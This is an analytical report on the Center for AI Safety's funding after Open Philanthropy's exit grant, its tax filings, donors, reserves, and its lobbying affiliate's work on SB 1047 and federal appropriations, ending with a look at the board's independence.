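The exit grant of $1,866,559 was small compared with the earlier grants. Spread over a year, it comes to about $156,000 a month. At that rate, the $9.2 million in general support from November 2022 and April 2023 would have lasted almost five years. Either CAIS still had most of that money, or it cost far more to run than the exit grant would cover. Open Philanthropy may have meant the grant to cover a year of basic costs, such as salaries and rent, or a year of its own share of the budget.

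Open Philanthropy's grant gave CAIS more unrestricted money and time to find other donors, whereas a funder that had lost all confidence in CAIS could have stopped paying at once. The grant therefore fits a break caused by a change in priorities or a disagreement over strategy better than one caused by the discovery of serious misconduct. Neither organization appears to have publicly confirmed any explanation, so what follows is inference.

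The first possible explanation for Open Philanthropy's exit is that CAIS's campaigning had become too public, or CAIS itself too independent, for its main funder. The exit came five months after the extinction statement. Some critics in AI safety have argued that Open Philanthropy avoids grantees who might embarrass it and has at times discouraged people from speaking bluntly to policymakers about AI risk. One of them suspected that the statement would never have appeared if Hendrycks had been more closely involved with Open Philanthropy's circle.

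The critics were describing Open Philanthropy's general habits, not explaining why it stopped funding CAIS. They also acknowledged that its caution might sometimes have prevented harm, for example by holding back people with little policy experience. Open Philanthropy was already CAIS's largest known donor when the statement came out, with $10.6 million in awards, so any pressure it put on grantees did not prevent this campaign. It could still have stopped funding CAIS afterwards because it disliked the result, but there is no direct evidence of this.

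FTX's claim is another possible reason. A funder might hesitate to give general support to a charity that could have to pay $6.5 million to a bankruptcy estate, because the gift might go to FTX's creditors. The exit grant would have covered less than a third of that sum. Relations between CAIS and the estate were also getting worse at the time. The unanswered request and the court motion both came in October 2023.

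But the clawback risk was already known in November 2022, when Molly warned grantees about it and Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CAIS. Open Philanthropy then awarded CAIS another $5.5 million by April 2023. Fear of a clawback can explain the timing only if something new happened over the summer, such as the telephone call in August. It also does not explain well why Open Philanthropy made an exit grant at all, since FTX's creditors could have claimed that money as easily as any other unrestricted gift.

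The dates do not show whether Open Philanthropy's exit was connected to the motion of 25 October or to the extinction statement, which came a whole summer before the exit. Open Philanthropy gives only the month of the exit grant, so it may have made the grant before or after the motion. It must also have decided to leave some time before it fixed the terms of a final grant.

Other explanations are more ordinary. The statement made CAIS famous, so Open Philanthropy may have thought CAIS could now raise money elsewhere. With FTX gone, many other AI safety groups were also asking Open Philanthropy for support, and it may have thought a dollar would be more useful to a group with no other likely funders. It could equally have changed its view of CAIS's research. These reasons would fit a friendly exit with a year's notice, but they have no more direct evidence than the other explanations.

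A general retreat from AI safety is easier to rule out as the reason for the exit from CAIS, because Open Philanthropy remained the largest funder in the field after 2023. Good Ventures announced in 2024 that it would leave a handful of smaller causes, which made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grantmaking, but that was months after the exit from CAIS.

### Grants after October 2023

Some websites say Open Philanthropy made another grant to CAIS in 2024. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's page for its November 2022 grant linked to the three 2023 grants but to no later ones. The list of links may be incomplete, but a new multimillion-dollar award would also have been strange after an exit grant. Such errors can arise when people confuse the year a foundation promises money with the year it pays.

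Coefficient Giving has made no publicly known grants to CAIS since changing its name from Open Philanthropy, but it may have made unpublished ones. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) notes that Coefficient Giving does not publish all of its AI safety grants. Good Ventures' tax return would eventually show such a grant if the foundation paid it directly, but a payment through a donor-advised fund would be hard to trace.

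## Income and spending from 2022 onward

CAIS still had enough money after Open Philanthropy stopped funding it. It took in more than it spent in each of its first three years and ended 2024 with $11.6 million in net assets, well over a year's costs. The table shows the totals from its Form 990 returns, which follow the calendar year.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus | Net assets at year end |
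|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $6,660,060 | $816,760 | $5,843,300 | $5,843,300 |
| 2023 | $16,089,191 | $8,134,449 | $7,954,742 | $8,538,240 |
| 2024 | $10,235,085 | $7,163,607 | $3,071,478 | $11,609,718 |

These figures exclude the Action Fund, which had revenue of about $3.6 million in 2024, according to Siviq, a site that republishes tax data.

The first period ran only from April to December 2022. Intellispect, which reproduces the main lines of that year's return, lists $391,675 for salaries, benefits and payroll taxes, or 48 percent of spending. Office space cost $92,893, legal fees $18,083 and travel $16,263.

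Spending rose tenfold in 2023. CAIS's field-building that year included a textbook, the Philosophy Fellowship, workshops on law and AI safety, student scholarships and another trojan competition, according to a CAIS description copied in Impala, a database of nonprofits. CAIS also said it had met more than 1,000 machine learning researchers at conference events. This work cost about $1.2 million, or 15 percent of the year's spending. The other $6.9 million had to pay for everything else, including research and the compute cluster.

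In 2024, the first full year after Open Philanthropy's exit, revenue fell by 36 percent and spending by 12 percent. Contributions were about $9.6 million, or 93.8 percent of revenue. The remaining $635,000 or so came mainly from investments and services. Much of it was probably interest, since a reserve of around $10 million would earn $400,000 at 4 percent.

The 2025 return was due by mid-November 2026 with the extension, but it does not appear to have been in the public databases by early December. The IRS received the charity's first return on the last day of the extended period, so it would not be unusual for this one to appear late.

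### How long the reserve would last

CAIS spent about $597,000 a month in 2024. At that rate, its net assets at the end of the year would have lasted a little over 19 months without new income, until about August 2026. Its net assets at the end of 2023 would have lasted between 12 and 13 months at that year's rate of $678,000 a month.

Donors' restrictions may have made the usable reserve smaller. At the end of 2022, all but $1,560 of CAIS's net assets carried such restrictions.

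The exit grant provided $156,000 a month over its intended year, less than a quarter of what CAIS was already spending. At the 2024 rate of spending, the grant would have lasted about three months, so Open Philanthropy must have meant it to cover only part of the budget.

### Which donor's money CAIS recorded in 2022

FTX's $6.5 million and Open Philanthropy's first grant of $5.16 million total $11.66 million, but CAIS recorded $6,658,500 in contributions for 2022. At least $5 million from these two funders was therefore not included in that year's revenue.

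CAIS's balance sheet shows $5,896,229 in cash at the end of 2022 and no grants receivable, which is money that donors have promised but not yet paid. All the revenue it recorded that year had therefore arrived by 31 December. Charities normally record a grant when the funder commits to it, so either Open Philanthropy paid before the new year or CAIS had a reason to record the grant in 2023, such as a condition in the agreement or a late signature.

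If CAIS recorded the whole Open Philanthropy grant in 2022, only $1,498,500 remains for FTX and all other donors, so another organization, such as a fiscal sponsor, would have received most of the FTX money. If CAIS instead recorded FTX's $6.5 million, only $158,500 remains for everyone else, and CAIS would have recorded almost all of the Open Philanthropy grant in 2023. The second explanation is simpler because it doesn't require an unknown intermediary and comes close to the reported total.

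The restrictions on the money are also slight evidence for it. CAIS's contributions minus its expenses come to $5,841,740, exactly the amount it reported as restricted net assets, so it evidently treated every donation that year as restricted. That is a little odd for a grant of general support, but possible, since accountants also class a gift as restricted if the donor means it for a later period.

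However, another organization probably paid at least some of the stipends for ML Safety Scholars, the summer course financed by FTX's Future Fund. The 2022 return shows no grants to individuals and does not mention the course in its description of the year's work. At the advertised stipend, the course's 63 graduates alone were due $283,500. The expense lines that could include this money, "all other expenses" and the amounts Intellispect does not itemize, total about $294,000, and they would also have to cover many of the costs of the workshop, the fellowship and the competition. Even so, the Future Fund's grant for the course was at most $490,000, about a tenth of the amount that needs explaining.

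The funder, Good Ventures Foundation, lists the $5.16 million in its *Return of Private Foundation* as paid between July 2022 and June 2023. Both possible dates fall within that period, so the return doesn't show which is correct. Grantable dates the payment to 2023, but it seems to use the year in which the foundation's accounting period ended.

### The $5.26 million gap in 2023

A charity's net assets normally rise by the amount of its surplus. CAIS's accounts fit this pattern to the dollar in 2022 and 2024, but not in 2023.

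| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net assets at the start | $0 | $5,843,300 | $8,538,240 |
| Surplus for the year | $5,843,300 | $7,954,742 | $3,071,478 |
| Expected at the end | $5,843,300 | $13,798,042 | $11,609,718 |
| Reported at the end | $5,843,300 | $8,538,240 | $11,609,718 |
| Difference | $0 | –$5,259,802 | $0 |

Nonprofits report such differences in Part XI of Form 990, which covers changes in net assets that did not pass through revenue or expenses. These include unrealized gains and losses on investments, corrections to earlier years and other changes. Written explanations go in Schedule O. An investment loss of this size is very unlikely, because CAIS had no investments at the start of 2023. The difference is therefore probably a correction or some other change, but the return's totals alone do not show which.

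The gap is within $100,000 of Open Philanthropy's first grant, so CAIS may have recorded that grant in one year and then moved it to the other. Repaying FTX, or setting money aside to do so, could also produce a gap of about this size. Both explanations are guesses.

### Dependence on Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy's three awards in 2023 totaled $7,325,288, or about 46 percent of CAIS's revenue that year. If CAIS also recorded the November 2022 grant in 2023, the total rises to $12,485,288, or about 78 percent. The cash and the restrictions at the end of 2022 make the higher figure somewhat more likely. When CAIS lost Open Philanthropy's support, it lost the source of nearly half its income or, if the higher figure is right, almost its only large funder.

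The date matters much less over a longer period. From 2022 to 2024, CAIS reported revenue of $32.98 million, of which Open Philanthropy's four grants make up 38 percent. The share would be about 45 percent if the gap in 2023 were a correction for money CAIS counted twice.

The funding relationship was far less important to Good Ventures than to CAIS. Good Ventures paid about $321 million in grants in the year to June 2023, and the two general support grants to CAIS in that period totaled $9.2 million, less than 3 percent of that amount.

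Good Ventures' return does not list the $1,433,000 grant that Open Philanthropy announced in February 2023 for the Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS prizes. Good Ventures may have paid it after June, or the money may have come through a donor-advised fund. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which runs many such funds, gave CAIS $1,455,200 in 2023, $22,200 more than the grant. This could be largely the same money, but the similar amounts do not prove it.

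### Donors after the exit

Grantable's list for 2024 has no single funder on the scale of Open Philanthropy.

| Payer | Amount in 2024 | Kind of payment |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $1,050,540 | Probably from donor-advised funds |
| Georgetown University | $360,869 | Subaward |
| OpenAI Foundation | $333,333 | Grant for safety research |
| Vanguard Charitable | $216,000 | Donor-advised fund |
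| Manifold for Charity | $190,000 | Grant for removing hazardous knowledge from AI models |
| Vivian & Paul Olum Charitable Foundation | $100,000 | General grant |
| Daffy Charitable Fund | $50,000 | Donor-advised fund |
| Good Forever Foundation | $1,000 | General grant |
| **Total** | **$2,301,742** | |

A subaward is part of a larger grant that the main recipient passes on to a partner, so the Georgetown money originally came from another funder. The list accounts for less than a quarter of CAIS's contributions that year. It also leaves out Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that provided prize money for a CAIS competition.

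The largest payment of 2024 also seems to be missing from the list. Impala lists it as more than $1.9 million but does not name the donor. No payer in the table gave that much, and the exit grant was slightly smaller. An AI-generated summary on the same site mentions two major funders, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and National Philanthropic Trust, both large sponsors of donor-advised funds. The trust is therefore the most likely source, although its tax return would be much better evidence.

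A payment of $1.9 million would be about a fifth of CAIS's contributions in 2024, which suggests that CAIS had become less dependent on any one source. But one person can give through several funds, so funding may be more concentrated among the original donors than among the listed payers.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the clearest example of an individual donor to CAIS after the exit. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes grant rounds on his behalf. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety* lists about $1 million from him in a 2024 round, but the site flags the entry as needing attention. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid a similar amount that year, so adding the two might count the same money twice.

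The 2025 round is better documented. Twelve evaluators estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant. Tallinn decided how much weight to give each evaluator and could adjust the results at the end. Applicants could also receive a "speculation grant" before the round finished. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists a final recommendation of $289,000 for CAIS. This was about $145,000 less than the $433,911 speculation grant CAIS had already been awarded, so it could expect no more money from the round. The same process recommended $772,000 for the Action Fund.

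Tallinn's support was useful but could not replace Open Philanthropy's. At the 2024 rate of spending, $433,911 would cover about three weeks of CAIS's expenses.

In late 2025, CAIS also asked readers of its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* to donate to its research and public education through a Giving Tuesday campaign. It is not clear how much the campaign raised.

For 2025, Impala lists three institutional donors without amounts: the DW Gore Family Foundation, Founders Pledge and, surprisingly, Good Ventures. The Good Ventures entry may be the exit grant under a later date, since the foundation's accounting year runs from July to June and databases sometimes date payments by filing year. It could also be a new grant that Good Ventures did not announce.

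### Money without a named giver

In 2024 CAIS received about $9.6 million in contributions. Payers in the table that do not sponsor donor-advised funds gave $985,202, and Tallinn gave about $1 million if Longterm Wiki is right. That leaves around $7.6 million, or 79 percent, without a named original donor. If Tallinn did not make that grant, the share would be 90 percent. Both percentages count money from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation as anonymous, which avoids counting Tallinn's grant twice if he gave it through the foundation.

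The three sponsors in the table gave $1.3 million of this money, and National Philanthropic Trust may have given another $1.9 million or more. Even the payer is unknown for at least $4.4 million.

The estimate for 2023 depends on when CAIS recorded Open Philanthropy's first grant. The table below shows both possibilities, in millions of dollars. It assumes that any 2022 contributions not from Open Philanthropy came from FTX, up to the known $6.5 million. The 2023 figures may also include some interest and fees.

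| Year | First Open Philanthropy grant recorded in 2023 | First Open Philanthropy grant recorded in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 2023 | 3.60 | 8.76 |
| 2024 | 7.62 | 7.62 |
| **Total** | **11.38** | **16.38** |
| **Share of three-year revenue** | **34%** | **50%** |

Between a third and a half of CAIS's revenue from 2022 to 2024 came from donors who have not been publicly named. If CAIS recorded the exit grant late, some revenue would shift between 2023 and 2024, but the total would not change. Counting Schmidt Sciences' prize money would lower the unattributed share slightly. Much of the remaining unattributed money could have come from a few wealthy people or from many small donors.

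## The charity and its lobbying arm

Hendrycks and his colleagues formed the Action Fund in July 2023, two months after CAIS published its statement on extinction. They do not appear to have explained the decision publicly, but the purpose is fairly clear from the fund's first tax return, which, as reproduced by Intellispect, lists programmes including "advocacy and lobbying to raise awareness of AI risks and promote legislation". The statement had brought CAIS the attention of several governments. To use that attention to get laws passed, CAIS would have to support particular bills, which a charity can do only to a limited extent.

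### The extinction statement of May 2023

The one-sentence statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS gathered several hundred signatures before releasing the text on 30 May 2023. The first signers included the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

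Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published a much longer open letter, in which it asked AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months. People who shared its worries but opposed a pause had a reason not to sign. CAIS's sentence proposed no remedy, so people who disagreed about remedies could all sign it. Hendrycks said at the time that a long list of proposed measures would have diluted the message. But the sentence gave ministers who agreed with it no guidance on what to do next.

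According to the Center for AI Safety's review of the year, *AISN #28* (2023), Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded to the statement by saying that his government was "looking very carefully at this". Asked about the statement, the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, said the country had to mitigate AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. The president of the European Commission quoted it in full in her State of the Union address.

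CAIS concluded that it had "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders" in the United States and Britain, but two polite answers are weak support for that claim. The European speech is better evidence because the president chose to include the sentence in one of her main speeches of the year, though it shows attention rather than a change in policy.

In the same year, CAIS advised the British government's AI task force on the scientific part of its AI Safety Summit. It also sent a proposed framework for regulating AI to the NTIA, an agency in the US Commerce Department, and helped start a $20 million grant fund for AI safety at the National Science Foundation. CAIS did not need a separate lobbying arm for this work, because agency inquiries and grant programmes are not legislation.

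CAIS has since led another public statement, in November 2026, about the risks that the AI company Anthropic was taking. *AISN #86* reported that more than 1,000 people had signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Because the statement criticized a company, it was not lobbying either.

### What a charity may spend on lobbying

Treasury rules distinguish two kinds of lobbying. A message to a legislator or the legislator's staff is direct lobbying if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. A message to the public is grass-roots lobbying if it does both of those things and also urges people to act, for example by calling their senator. Applied to an organization like CAIS, the rules work out roughly like this:

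| Activity | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Publishing a test of what AI models know about biological weapons | Not lobbying, because no bill is involved |
| Publishing a study that weighs a bill fairly and comes out in favour of it | Not lobbying, unless it tells readers to contact legislators |
| Testifying on a bill after a committee's written request | Not lobbying |
| Emailing a senator's office to ask for a vote | Direct lobbying |
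| Asking newsletter readers to phone the governor about a bill | Grass-roots lobbying |

A charity can therefore be very active in politics without lobbying. If it does lobby, one of two tests determines how much it may do.

By default, lobbying may be "no substantial part" of what a charity does. Congress never defined "substantial". MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, cites a 1955 case in which a court decided that 5 percent of an organization's time and effort was not substantial. But one old case is little to rely on, and unpaid effort counts as well as money. Five percent of CAIS's 2024 spending was about $358,000, with no guarantee that the IRS would accept that amount.

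Charities complained about this vagueness, and in 1976 Congress gave them an alternative, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. Under section 501(h) of the tax code, a charity can choose to have the IRS judge its lobbying by a scale of spending. It does so by filing a short form, Form 5768, and the choice stays in force until the charity revokes it. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out the scale, which allows a smaller percentage as a charity grows. CAIS spent $7,163,607 in 2024, so its limit would have been:

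| Part of the year's spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $5,663,607 | 5% | $283,180 |
| **Total: $7,163,607** | | **$508,180** |

This limit is about 7 percent of the budget. No more than a quarter of the limit, or $127,045, could go on grass-roots lobbying. The true limit might be slightly lower, because the scale leaves out some fundraising and investment costs. The limit stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year.

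A charity that goes over the limit pays a 25 percent tax on the excess. If CAIS had spent $700,000 on lobbying in 2024, the excess would have been $191,820 and the tax $47,955. It would lose its exemption only if it overspent heavily across a four-year period. The Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election* lists other advantages of the scale: volunteers' work does not count towards the limit, and the charity's managers face no personal penalty if it spends too much.

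The scale suits an organization that expects to lobby a little and wants to know exactly how much it can do. It is not clear whether CAIS has chosen the scale or how much lobbying it has reported. Schedule C of its tax return would show both. Charities that have chosen the scale fill in a different part of that schedule from those that haven't.

### The Action Fund's first two years

The Action Fund was ready to lobby within about two months, and its federal lobbying registration took effect on 11 September 2023. The same month, the IRS issued a letter recognizing its tax status, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)*, and the Action Fund hired Varun Krovi, a former congressional chief of staff who is now its executive director. The CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Team*, which lists only Krovi, credits him with a key role in shaping the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes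 American chip factories, and the AI risk guidelines of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The public launch came much later, in July 2024, when CAIS and the Action Fund held an event in Washington for more than 100 people, including several members of Congress. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, and Representative French Hill, a Republican, gave the main speeches. Hendrycks spoke on a panel with Jaan Tallinn, whose money supports both organizations.

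| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $718,870 | $3,577,153 |
| Expenses | $139,139 | $2,394,762 |
| Net assets at year end | $579,731 | $1,762,122 |
| Employees | 2 | 4 |

Krovi's pay of $80,208 made up more than half of the 2023 spending. The Action Fund paid $16,415 to lawyers that year and nothing to outside lobbyists.

In 2024 it spent 17 times as much. The return, which Siviq reproduces line by line, shows that most of the money went to people outside the organization:

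| Expense in 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Outside lobbyists | $501,237 |
| Lawyers | $476,914 |
| Other outside services | $765,098 |
| Its own staff | $570,202 |
| Everything else | $81,311 |

Outside firms and contractors received 73 percent of the total, and advertising cost $164. Krovi's pay and benefits came to $293,975, about half of staff costs, and Nathan Calvin, the senior policy counsel, received $132,280.

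By a rough estimate, CAIS might have exceeded the lobbying limit for charities in 2024 without a separate body. If one charity had done everything that both organizations did that year, it would have spent $9,558,369, of which the 501(h) scale would have allowed about $628,000 for lobbying. The outside lobbyists cost $501,237, which would have left about $127,000. If Krovi and Calvin spent more than about 30 percent of their time on lobbying, their pay would have taken the charity over its limit, even without counting any of the legal fees or other services.

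A single charity could perhaps have run a smaller version of the 2024 campaign, but it could not have expanded it and would have had to track every hour and every call to action against the limit. The case for splitting is weaker on the 2023 figures, since the Action Fund spent so little, but Hendrycks and his colleagues were presumably planning for the following year.

### Federal lobbying in 2025

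Longterm Wiki says the Action Fund spent about $420,000 on federal lobbying in 2025, with $310,000 going to its own lobbying and $110,000 to the firm Michael Best. The site cites the Senate's lobbying database but marks the figure as unverifiable because its automated check found only an empty search form there.

Even if both figures are correct, adding them may count the same money twice. An organization that employs its own lobbyists must report all its federal lobbying costs, including fees to outside firms, and those firms report the same fees as income. If the Action Fund followed this rule, the $310,000 already includes the $110,000, and the true total is $310,000. This can be checked in the quarterly reports in the Senate database.

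Neither number is directly comparable to the $501,237 from 2024. That sum covers only outside lobbyists, and some of it probably paid for lobbying in California, which federal reports leave out.

### What the two organizations share

The law allows a charity and a lobbying group to have the same president, employ the same people part-time and rent the same office. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the limit on charities' lobbying and noted that a charity could still lobby through a separate affiliate. The main condition was that the charity must not subsidize the affiliate, since taxpayers would then be helping to pay for lobbying.

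In practice this means dividing shared costs between the two groups. If an employee earning $100,000 a year spends three-quarters of their time working for the charity and a quarter for the lobbying group, the lobbying group should pay $25,000 of the salary and a matching share of the benefits and rent. The charity may also make grants to the lobbying group but should restrict them to research or education. Under the 501(h) rules, an unrestricted grant or free office space counts as the charity's own lobbying to the extent that the recipient lobbies. The lobbying group can give money to the charity with few restrictions.

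The filings show some overlap between CAIS and the Action Fund. Hendrycks is president of the Action Fund and worked five hours a week for it in 2023 and 2024. Bri Treece, its secretary in 2023, worked 15 hours a week. The Action Fund paid neither of them, and the filings don't show whether they volunteered or another employer, such as CAIS, covered their time. The Action Fund's 2024 return lists the charity's website, safe.ai, as its own.

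That return also lists $98,798 in donated services or use of facilities, without naming the donor. CAIS is an obvious candidate, since the Action Fund spent only $17,540 on premises, but free work by a law firm would be reported the same way. If the donation did come from CAIS and all of it counted as lobbying, it would use up about a fifth of the charity's lobbying limit for the year.

The Action Fund reported no related organizations on its 2024 Form 990, so it did not have to file Schedule R, which covers transactions with such organizations. Although the group carries CAIS's name and CAIS calls it a sister organization, two nonprofits are related under the tax definition only if one controls the other or the same people control both, which generally takes a majority of the board. The Action Fund had two voting directors in 2024, so one seat was not a majority. Judging by how the return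 classifies their pay, the directors were Krovi and Hendrycks.

The answer affects how to read the Action Fund's report that one of its two directors was independent. Krovi can't be the independent one, because the Action Fund employed him. Hendrycks qualifies only if he received no salary from a related organization. If CAIS still paid him, he counts as independent only because CAIS does not count as related.

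Another answer on the same form suggests the opposite. The Action Fund reported that its accounts were audited only as part of a consolidated audit. Accountants usually consolidate two nonprofits when one controls the other. Yet the audited revenue on the return, $3,675,951, is exactly the Action Fund's own revenue plus the donated help, and does not appear to include the charity's $10 million. The preparer may have ticked the wrong box.

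The Action Fund reported no contributions from related organizations in either year, but it could still have received money from CAIS. It recorded everything it received under "all other contributions", which is where a grant from CAIS would appear if the Action Fund did not regard CAIS as related. CAIS's own return would be more informative, because a charity has to list the organizations to which it makes substantial grants.

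### SB 1047

The Action Fund's largest known project was a California bill. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. It applied to very expensive AI models. According to InfluenceWatch, it would have required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model under their control, check their compliance each year, and report safety incidents. The original bill would also have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, but the legislature later removed that provision.

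The Action Fund was one of the bill's three sponsors, with Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organization that backs it from the start. Sponsors often help draft the bill, find witnesses and organize supporters. This is lobbying, and the Action Fund's 2024 tax return lists the bill as part of its work.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024), its review of that year, describes a wide coalition behind the bill, including more than 70 academic researchers, more than 120 employees of leading AI companies, several large unions and the actors' guild SAG-AFTRA. Supporters made over 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September, and more than 7,000 people signed a petition. CAIS also lists "77% of California voters" among the supporters, which must be a poll result.

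The state senate passed the bill in May 2024 and the full legislature approved it in August. Opponents included large technology companies and investors, some of whom attacked Hendrycks over his stake in Gray Swan, an AI safety company. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models, regardless of how they were used, and could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

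Under tax law, CAIS could have sponsored SB 1047 itself, within its limit on lobbying spending, but the Action Fund could lobby on a larger scale. A campaign to get thousands of people to phone the governor is grass-roots lobbying, and the charity could have spent at most about $127,000 on that for the year, while the Action Fund could spend whatever it raised.

### Money for the US AI Safety Institute

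In Washington, the Action Fund sought funding for the US AI Safety Institute, a new office within NIST that tested advanced models. It organized a letter from more than 80 technology organizations asking Congress to fully fund NIST's AI work. It also arranged a letter from members of both parties in Congress, and CAIS says this secured $10 million for the institute.

An appropriation is legislation, so both letters were lobbying. The sum was about four times the Action Fund's total spending in 2024, which would be a very good return if the letters made the difference. That is hard to establish, because the 80 signatories also wanted the money and many had their own lobbyists. CAIS's account is evidence that the Action Fund helped lead the effort, but Congress might have provided the same amount anyway.

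### From societal risks to American leadership

The Action Fund has changed how it describes its aims. In its returns for 2023 and 2024, it described its mission as promoting state and federal policies that "reduce societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence", almost the same words CAIS uses. On its website, it now says it works for policies that "maintain U.S. leadership in AI" and protect against national security threats. The page does not mention extinction. The fund's four priorities are American chip manufacturing, the security of computing hardware, the prevention of malicious use, and US leadership in global cooperation on safe AI.

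The change probably has a lot to do with Donald Trump's election victory. At the end of 2024, CAIS wrote that it looked forward to working with the incoming administration "to help secure the US from AI risks". National security was a more promising subject with that administration than international safety rules. CAIS has since funded a separate affiliate, the Frontier Security Institute, to work on the same theme.

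It is less certain that the Action Fund's goals changed. Its 2024 return, which Krovi signed in November 2025, still gave the old mission, and the website's appeal for donations still mentions reducing "global-scale risk". Some of the newer priorities also grew out of the charity's earlier work. In August 2024 CAIS held a workshop on governing AI through computing hardware, with 20 participants, 14 of them professors who specialize in hardware security. People worried about either extinction or China could want the government to know where the most powerful chips are.

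A policy that helps American companies stay ahead may also help them build dangerous systems sooner, a trade-off that CAIS avoids in its research. Hardware security and limits on malicious use clearly fit the original mission. The connection is less clear for chip manufacturing support, although this could make it easier for the US government to control the supply of chips.

### Known donors

The Action Fund's public return lists its contributors' names, addresses and contribution amounts as "restricted". Other sources identify only one large donor. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Inc* lists $1.6 million from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round. If the money arrived that year, it made up about 45 percent of the Action Fund's contributions. The return shows no promised grants outstanding at the end of December, so the Action Fund had already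 received any part of the award it had recorded by then.

In both 2024 and 2025, Tallinn's awards to the Action Fund appear to have been larger than those recommended for the charity in the same rounds. This makes sense for the Action Fund because its budget is much smaller and the tax deduction gives American donors a reason to prefer CAIS. It also makes sense for Tallinn, who is Estonian and may have less use for a US deduction than most of CAIS's other wealthy supporters.

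### Secrecy and deductible money

Critics of 501(c)(4) groups object that they let wealthy people influence politics anonymously. *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment*, by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, suggests that donors' relative anonymity may help explain why such groups have become more active in election campaigns.

Transformer raised the objection against Public First Action, another AI safety group, which had passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to political committees that spend on elections. The article is less critical of ordinary issue advocacy, and accepts that disclosing who funds it is arguably not vital. The Action Fund's work fits that second category, at least for 2024, when it reported no campaign activity and no grants to other organizations. But it did try to change state and federal law, and Californians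 could not find out who had paid for more than half of that year's work.

Even if CAIS had done all the lobbying itself, it could have kept its donors' names out of the public copy of its return, although the IRS would have seen them. The division into two bodies is therefore not the main cause of this secrecy. The lobbying arm's donors may even be easier to identify than the charity's. Tallinn alone probably gave almost half of the lobbying arm's contributions in 2024, while most of the charity's contributions have no named original donor. But Tallinn can be identified only because he disclosed his grants voluntarily.

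Supporters reply that such arrangements protect taxpayers, because the tax deduction for donations is a partial public subsidy and a separate body keeps that subsidy from funding lobbying. The argument is sound in principle, and the Action Fund's separate accounts and staff are some evidence that CAIS takes the rule seriously.

CAIS's own publicity blurs the distinction. Its review of 2024 lists SB 1047 and the $10 million for the AI Safety Institute among its achievements, though it credits the Action Fund with the work. The review ends with a request for tax-deductible donations to CAIS, so a reader could easily believe that a deductible gift would pay for work on bills like SB 1047. Such gifts should not pay for that work, and whether any do depends on how the two organizations divide the cost of shared staff and offices. They would normally set this out in a written cost-sharing agreement,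 which neither has to publish.

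## Board, leadership and staff from 2022 to 2026

CAIS's board of directors would normally consider any agreement to share costs with the Action Fund. Nobody owns a US charity, not even its founder, so legal authority rests with the board. The board approves the budget, hires the executive director and sets their pay, and can dismiss them, usually by majority vote. In most charities, board members also choose their own successors.

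CAIS's tax return for 2022 lists three directors, according to Intellispect. Hendrycks was president, worked 40 hours a week and was the only one paid a salary. Zhang, the treasurer, and Rune Kvist, who held no office, each worked five hours a week. If the board decided by majority vote, as is usual, Zhang and Kvist could together have dismissed Hendrycks, though Zhang was hardly neutral because he had co-founded CAIS with him.

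A board can also find it hard to use its power against a founder. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it, according to Fan and Nguyen in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. CAIS is far smaller and has no investors, but Hendrycks has led its research and is its best-known spokesman. If the board dismissed him, some staff and donors might leave too.

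Jaan Tallinn, a donor to both CAIS and the Action Fund, joined the board after 2022. He was a member by 4 December 2023, according to SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), a biography on the website of a Singapore conference on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn* still lists him as a board member. His known gifts cover only a small part of the charity's costs, so he may influence it more through his vote on the budget than through his donations.

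### How many directors are independent

An organization filing Form 990 reports how many voting directors it has and how many of them are independent. A director is not independent if the organization or a related one employs them, pays them more than $10,000 as a contractor, or has certain other dealings with them or their family. Donations of any size do not affect independence, so Tallinn can count as independent on the form while being one of CAIS's largest known donors.

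CAIS could have reported two independent directors for 2022, because neither Zhang nor Kvist was paid. Only Kvist was independent in the ordinary sense, since Zhang had co-founded the organization and helped run it. Kvist is not among CAIS's known donors.

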